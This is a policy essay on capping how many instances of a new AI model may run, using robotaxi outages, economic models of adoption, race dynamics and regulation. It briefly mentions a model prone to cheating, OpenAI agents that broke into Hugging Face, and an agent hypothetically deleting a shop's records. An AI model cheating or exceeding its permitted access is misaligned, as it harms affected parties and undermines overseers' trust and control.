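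The remote staff were a shared resource, as servers are for a language model. Suppose they can answer 30 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once in ten hours of driving, they can support 18,000 cars. In a blackout, when each car asks every 20 minutes, they can support only 600. If the company has 1,000 cars on the streets, about 400 will be standing still at any time, and the company would have seen no sign of this problem in the months before. Agents that ask a person to approve risky steps could get stuck in the same way, so a developer should set its ceiling by how many people could respond on a bad day.

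*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reports that Waymo designed its confirmation process when its fleet was smaller and said after the outage that it was adapting the process to its current scale. In the article, the robotaxi safety specialists Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman argue that operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures.

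Nobody in the city government could stop the cars directly. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, could not reach the company at first, but when he did, it stopped the service at his demand. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). A developer stopping thousands of agents may need a similar procedure, in which each agent first reaches a point where it can safely stop. From July 2028, a California law will require operators to notify local governments of systemwide failures, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

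The cause of a robotaxi outage in Wuhan, in central China, seems to have been inside the operator's own system. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The police said nobody was hurt, though Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

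The police blamed a suspected "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars' software or in servers they all rely on. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for one malfunctioning car, but a hundred cars stopping at once block the roads that help would use to reach them. The harm therefore probably grows faster than the number of cars. A smaller fleet with the same fault would have trapped fewer people and been easier to clear.

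### Limits on where the cars may go

After Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes in 2026, California restricted where they could drive but not how many could operate. On 11 November, the DMV banned them from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The danger came from one type of road, so the ban covered only that type and city rides continued. Similarly, when engineers know which tool is causing harm, taking it away from every instance of a model can be better than lowering the ceiling. The ban would not have helped with the San Francisco power failure, which affected ordinary streets.

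Waymo had already tried a narrower restriction. On 6 November it changed where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed lanes, but three days later three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 such cases between 1 October and the recall of about 4,500 cars later in November. That is about one case for every 400 cars, but Waymo recalled them all because any of them might drive into a closed lane.

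Waymo had recalled about 3,900 cars for similar behaviour in June. Its November recall covered about 600 more, so the fleet had apparently grown while the fault remained. A ceiling tied to the repair would have kept the fleet at 3,900 until Waymo showed that its cars reliably recognised closed lanes.

California's ban applied only within the state, but Waymo used the software elsewhere too. It also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and continued to test on freeways with trained people behind the wheel.

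## The cost of waiting and who could require a cap

When a developer holds a new model at a small stage, both the developer and the customers who would have used the model lose out from the delay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes a 2025 interview in which OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted that some long-term risks of AI are hard to imagine. He thought the only way to deal with them was to "ship product and learn".

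### The case for a quick release

Suppose a company sells $1 billion of services a week, and a new model would raise that by 10%. Holding the model at 5% of traffic costs the company $95 million in sales each week. If the disaster it fears would cost it $10 billion, a week's delay is worth the lost sales only if it makes that disaster at least 0.95 percentage points less likely. The first week might do that, but the tenth probably won't, because by then the engineers will have found most of the faults that a small rollout can reveal.

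A cap also hurts customers if the new model is better than the old one. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far less prone to cheating than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a cap on Astra would have kept most people on the model that cheated more.

In the earlier example, failures among 100,000 instances of the old model cost $10,000 a day on average. If the new model halves that, a cap of 5,000 instances costs customers $4,750 a day in failures that a full rollout would have avoided. The cap saves $95 million on any day when a common cause makes the new model fail but would not have affected the old one. On average, the cap therefore saves more than it costs if the chance of this happening on a given day is above 1 in 20,000.

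The earlier figure for that chance was 1 in 100,000, so this cap would cost more than it saved. Someone could still want it, because $4,750 a day is affordable and a $100 million loss may not be. But a developer that caps a model for months when it is clearly safer in ordinary use is probably doing harm.

Some faults also appear only at scale. Waymo could not have learned from 50 cars that a blackout would overwhelm its remote staff. Gans (2024) argues more broadly in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that a laboratory can find a system's direct effects, but not what happens once millions of people change their behaviour in response. Students might lose interest in their work because AI has made it harder to assess, and a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial might change how people behave after a year.

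Speed matters most for security updates. Suppose 100,000 computers have a weakness that attackers are already using to break into 50 of them an hour, at a cost of $10,000 each. Every hour without the update costs $500,000. If one update in 200 crashes every computer that receives it, at $1,000 each, releasing to everyone at once has an expected cost of $500,000. A 15-minute canary would catch most such crashes and costs about $125,000, so it is worth having. A four-hour canary costs about $2 million, which is more than the expected cost of the crashes.

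Even the prospect of regulation can discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

### When economists favour going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back.

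Nobody in this model learns anything by using the technology. People learn by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If p is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which it would arrive, p falls at the rate λ·p·(1 − p). A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds

p × λ × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss from then on).

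In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

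A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little when the gains still to come are so large. But only the more dangerous sectors have to wait longer for the faster technology. When I put the figures into the adoption rule, the least dangerous sectors should start after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one.

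The result depends heavily on irreversibility. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss in the rule would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. A developer that hosts its own model is fairly close to that case because it can return customers to the old version within hours. It is not close if it publishes the model's weights or if its agents send payments that nobody can recall.

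Gans instead assumes that people discover harm only by using AI. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of use and, if it is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner believes it is harmful with probability h. If it is harmful and the planner releases it to a share x of the economy in the first period, people discover the harm with probability x.

Suppose that the planner can undo the release. Full release at once is then best whenever

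h ≤ (1 + δ)·b / (d + δ·b),

where δ is the value of the second period relative to the first. (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would release only if h was below 25%. A planner who learns from use should release if h is up to 39%. At h = 35%, the first period loses 0.4 on average, but there is a 65% chance that AI proves harmless and is worth 0.9 afterwards, which more than makes up for it.

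Gans compares the best first-period release with what a planner would choose if learning were impossible:

| | Release can be undone | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| People learn in the laboratory or by waiting | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a planner who would release AI even without learning anything more. With the same figures and an irreversible release, an optimist who puts h at 20% should first release to about two-thirds of the economy. A mild pessimist who puts it at 27% should release to a little under half, rather than to nobody.

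The case for speed depends on the assumption that a 10% release has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm. For many faults, a small release reveals nearly as much as a full one, as the 30,000-session calculation showed. If a 10% release were certain to reveal the harm, the planner at h = 35% would lose 0.04 in the first period instead of 0.4, and the whole plan would be worth about three times as much. In a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends running more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, not pausing development.

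Together, the two models support a cap when the harm is hard to undo and a few instances, or time alone, can reveal the fault. They support a broad release when a rollback repairs most of the damage and the fault appears only when many instances run.

### Why a developer's own cap is likely to be too high

Both models first ask what would be best for everyone. A developer deciding alone counts only its own share of the gains and losses.

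Suppose that each instance brings $1,000 of benefit during a stage, and that the expected harm is $0.10 × C², where C is the cap. (As in an earlier example, harm grows with the square of the number of instances.) Benefit minus harm is largest at

1,000 / (2 × 0.10) = 5,000 instances.

Now suppose that the developer keeps half of the benefit, with its customers getting the rest, and pays for a tenth of the harm. It does best at

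500 / (2 × 0.01) = 25,000 instances.

At that cap, the developer expects to make $6.25 million, while society as a whole, including the developer, loses $37.5 million. In general, the developer's preferred cap is c/s times the cap that is best for society, where c is the developer's share of the benefit and s is its share of the harm.

This ratio can also be below one. A developer that collected little of the benefit and paid for most of the harm would be too cautious, and Gans notes that economists of innovation usually worry about new technology spreading too slowly. But AI developers' share of the harm is probably small. If an agent deletes a shop's records, the shop, its customers and its suppliers all lose. A cap is meant to prevent very large losses, but a company can't pay out more than it has, so it can ignore the part of such a loss that would exceed its funds.

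Acemoglu and Lensman find the same bias across a whole economy. Firms that bear only part of the damage they cause adopt a new technology too early, and those whose use does the most harm may adopt it first. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI-written disinformation that damages democracy. A single tax on all use would delay every firm without changing that order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the most harmful uses until the risk is low enough and leaving the rest unrestricted. For a new model, this suggests a separate, lower cap for dangerous uses such as moving money.

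Guerreiro and colleagues model the size of a trial directly. A developer can release an algorithm to n people before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The chance that the trial reveals the algorithm's risks is (n/κ)^α, where κ (kappa) is the number of users that would make it certain and α (alpha) is below 1, so the first users teach the most. The best trial has

n = κ × (α·Λ·N/κ)^(1/(1−α))

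users, up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population, and Λ (capital lambda) is the expected value of the information divided by the cost of exposing one more person.

The developer's Λ is too high because the developer ignores harm to others. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the developer is more optimistic than society about the risks, which raises Λ further. If α is one half, a developer whose Λ is twice society's runs a trial with four times as many people as society would choose, but is only twice as likely to learn anything.

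A tax equal to the harm would correct this if everyone agreed about the risks. But a developer that thinks the risk is close to zero expects to pay almost no tax, so it does not change its behavior. The regulator could charge for the expected harm in advance, but it would need to know what the developer believes to get the amount right, and the developer would have a reason to lie.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a limit on the number of users avoids the problem. The regulator sets the limit from its own estimate of the risk, then approves or withdraws the algorithm after seeing the results. It doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because a developer who wants a larger trial will run the largest one allowed.

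But they measure success by the regulator's own beliefs, so if the regulator is too fearful, the limit they call best would be too low. They also assume the developer can undo the release. If it can't, a trial is no use and the regulator can only approve or forbid the release.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from waiting. They assume that firms take more risk than society would like, that nobody can reverse an increase in scale, and that the regulator doesn't know exactly how a firm learns or what it wants. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Society does no worse if a firm stays below the cap, because a risk-loving firm that slows down must have learned something worrying.

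They also find that this is the only such policy a regulator would still want to follow at every later stage, so it doesn't depend on a promise the regulator might break. Their cap is close to a deployment ceiling that rises with evidence, but the technology they study is either good or bad and can't behave well to get the cap raised.

### Rivals who do not wait

A developer that wants a lower cap also has to consider its competitors. Suppose two developers each make $100 million a week, and releasing without a cap costs each an expected $20 million from shared faults. If both use caps, each avoids that cost but loses $10 million in sales. If only one does, it avoids the cost but loses $40 million in sales to the other.

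| | Rival uses a cap | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses a cap | $90 million | $60 million |
| Developer does not | $120 million | $80 million |

The table shows what the developer earns. The developer earns more without a cap whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Each therefore ends up with $80 million, when each could have had $90 million if both had used a cap.

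A cap adopted by only one developer can increase the largest possible loss. If the developer turns away 95,000 sessions and all of them go to a rival that already runs 100,000, then 195,000 instances share one set of weights. At $1,000 per instance, a failure common to all of them would cost $195 million. The developer can avoid this by serving those customers its old version, so a cap works much better when the old version is good enough that people stay.

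Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early formal model of such a race, in which teams compete to build a powerful AI first and can go faster by neglecting safety. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, or when they know more about one another's progress. Openness alone may therefore not make the race safer.

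### What the companies said about pace in 2026

Anthropic changed its position on acting alone in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of the table above, since a company that pauses without a lead may lose customers without making the world safer.

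Seven months later its chief executive called for all AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that other countries, including China, eventually join.

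None of the three steps limits how many instances of a finished model may run. Slower development would still reduce the loss from a cautious rollout, since a developer could keep a new version at a small stage for longer before a successor replaced it. If a trigger occurs on average one day in 100, watching for 60 days instead of 30 raises the chance of seeing it from 26% to 45%.

Altman agreed that weekend and promised evaluators the same access. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed outside auditors but warned against letting a few companies control the technology.

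Amodei wanted antitrust waivers because competition law could stop rival companies from agreeing to slow down. Altman didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. Amodei's concern seems well founded for a deployment cap. If competitors agreed on how many instances each would sell, they would look very much like a cartel restricting supply, whatever their motives. This problem would not arise if a government set the same limits.

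Opponents attacked both the plan and Amodei, who proposed it. David Sacks, a technology investor, questioned his motives. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. If either government thinks it is racing the other, the table above applies to countries as well as companies.

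Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and talking of a $30 trillion market. A leader gains if everyone stops where they are. The company filed its registration statement for the share sale on 26 October, six weeks after the essay, according to the references in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a similar tension at Musk's xAI, which had raised $20 billion to build faster.

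These motives don't make the argument wrong. A promise that requires a company to make a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was such a sacrifice, and so was delaying Astra.

Some researchers who favour speed limits doubted that it was time to impose them. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looked premature because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm since.

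### Insurers, customers and platforms

An insurer has the most direct financial reason to want a cap, because a fault in one model could produce claims from all the insurer's clients on the same day. If an insurer can afford to lose $50 million in one event, and each faulty instance costs it $1,000, it can cover at most 50,000 instances of any one model. If 1,000 clients each run 100 instances of the same model, the total is 100,000, twice that limit.

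An insurer could charge clients more for using a new model, refuse new clients who use it, or make a cap a condition of cover. So far some insurers have preferred to leave the market. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Harris and Criddle that major insurers were seeking to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. An exclusion protects the insurer, but it leaves the loss with the client and removes a party that could have required a cap.

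Large customers can limit their own exposure. A bank can refuse to move to a new version until others have used it for three months, or limit how many agents it runs. But it can't see how many instances the developer runs for everyone else, so it can't protect itself against a failure that hits its suppliers. It could ask for that number in the contract, and a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars might get it.

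Platforms have more power, because a supplier that breaks their rules can lose access to its market. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft tightened the rules for security companies in the Microsoft Virus Initiative. Since April 2025, these companies have had to release updates to Windows computers in successive groups and monitor the effects. CrowdStrike's release of the faulty file to every customer at once would have broken that rule. Microsoft's public account of the rule doesn't give a size for the first group.

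Amazon, Google and Microsoft could cap the number of instances of the AI models they sell through their clouds. They already run many of the machines and could count the instances. But they earn money from every session, and each competes with or has invested in some of the developers it would restrict.

### Governments

In October 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Australia's cybersecurity centre published *Safe Software Deployment*, a guide for software makers. It advises them to test a release on their own staff and then on a canary group before widening it in controlled steps. The advice is voluntary and covers software in general, and it sets no limit on the size of a step.

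The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to the subject. For the most capable models, it lists staged access as one example of a safety measure. A developer might first admit only vetted users, then widen access as monitoring results come in. Developers may choose other measures instead.

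The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there can use it. High impact is one of the criteria for imposing extra duties, but the developer can keep adding users past that number. The Act, the Code, and the US and Australian guide set no maximum number of instances. The nearest equivalent is still the US limit on exempt vehicles.

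Regulators have experience with limited trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox in 2015, in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers under supervision. Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators that have since opened sandboxes, and the AI Act provides for them too. A sandbox for AI agents could limit simultaneous instances as well as customers.

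Any cap written into law would quickly become outdated as agents became faster. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A law could instead require the developer to show that it could pay for the harm if every instance it runs failed, so that the cap would depend on how much the developer could pay. As harm per instance rose, the permitted number would fall without a new vote.

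Gans discusses a proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2023) for governments to set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which could revise a cap every month. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to check the regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that fall short.

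Whoever set the cap would need to know how many instances were running, and only the developer has that count. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so those evaluators could check the count. But the companies offered that access for assessing models and safeguards, and a cap would also require them to share the size of their business.
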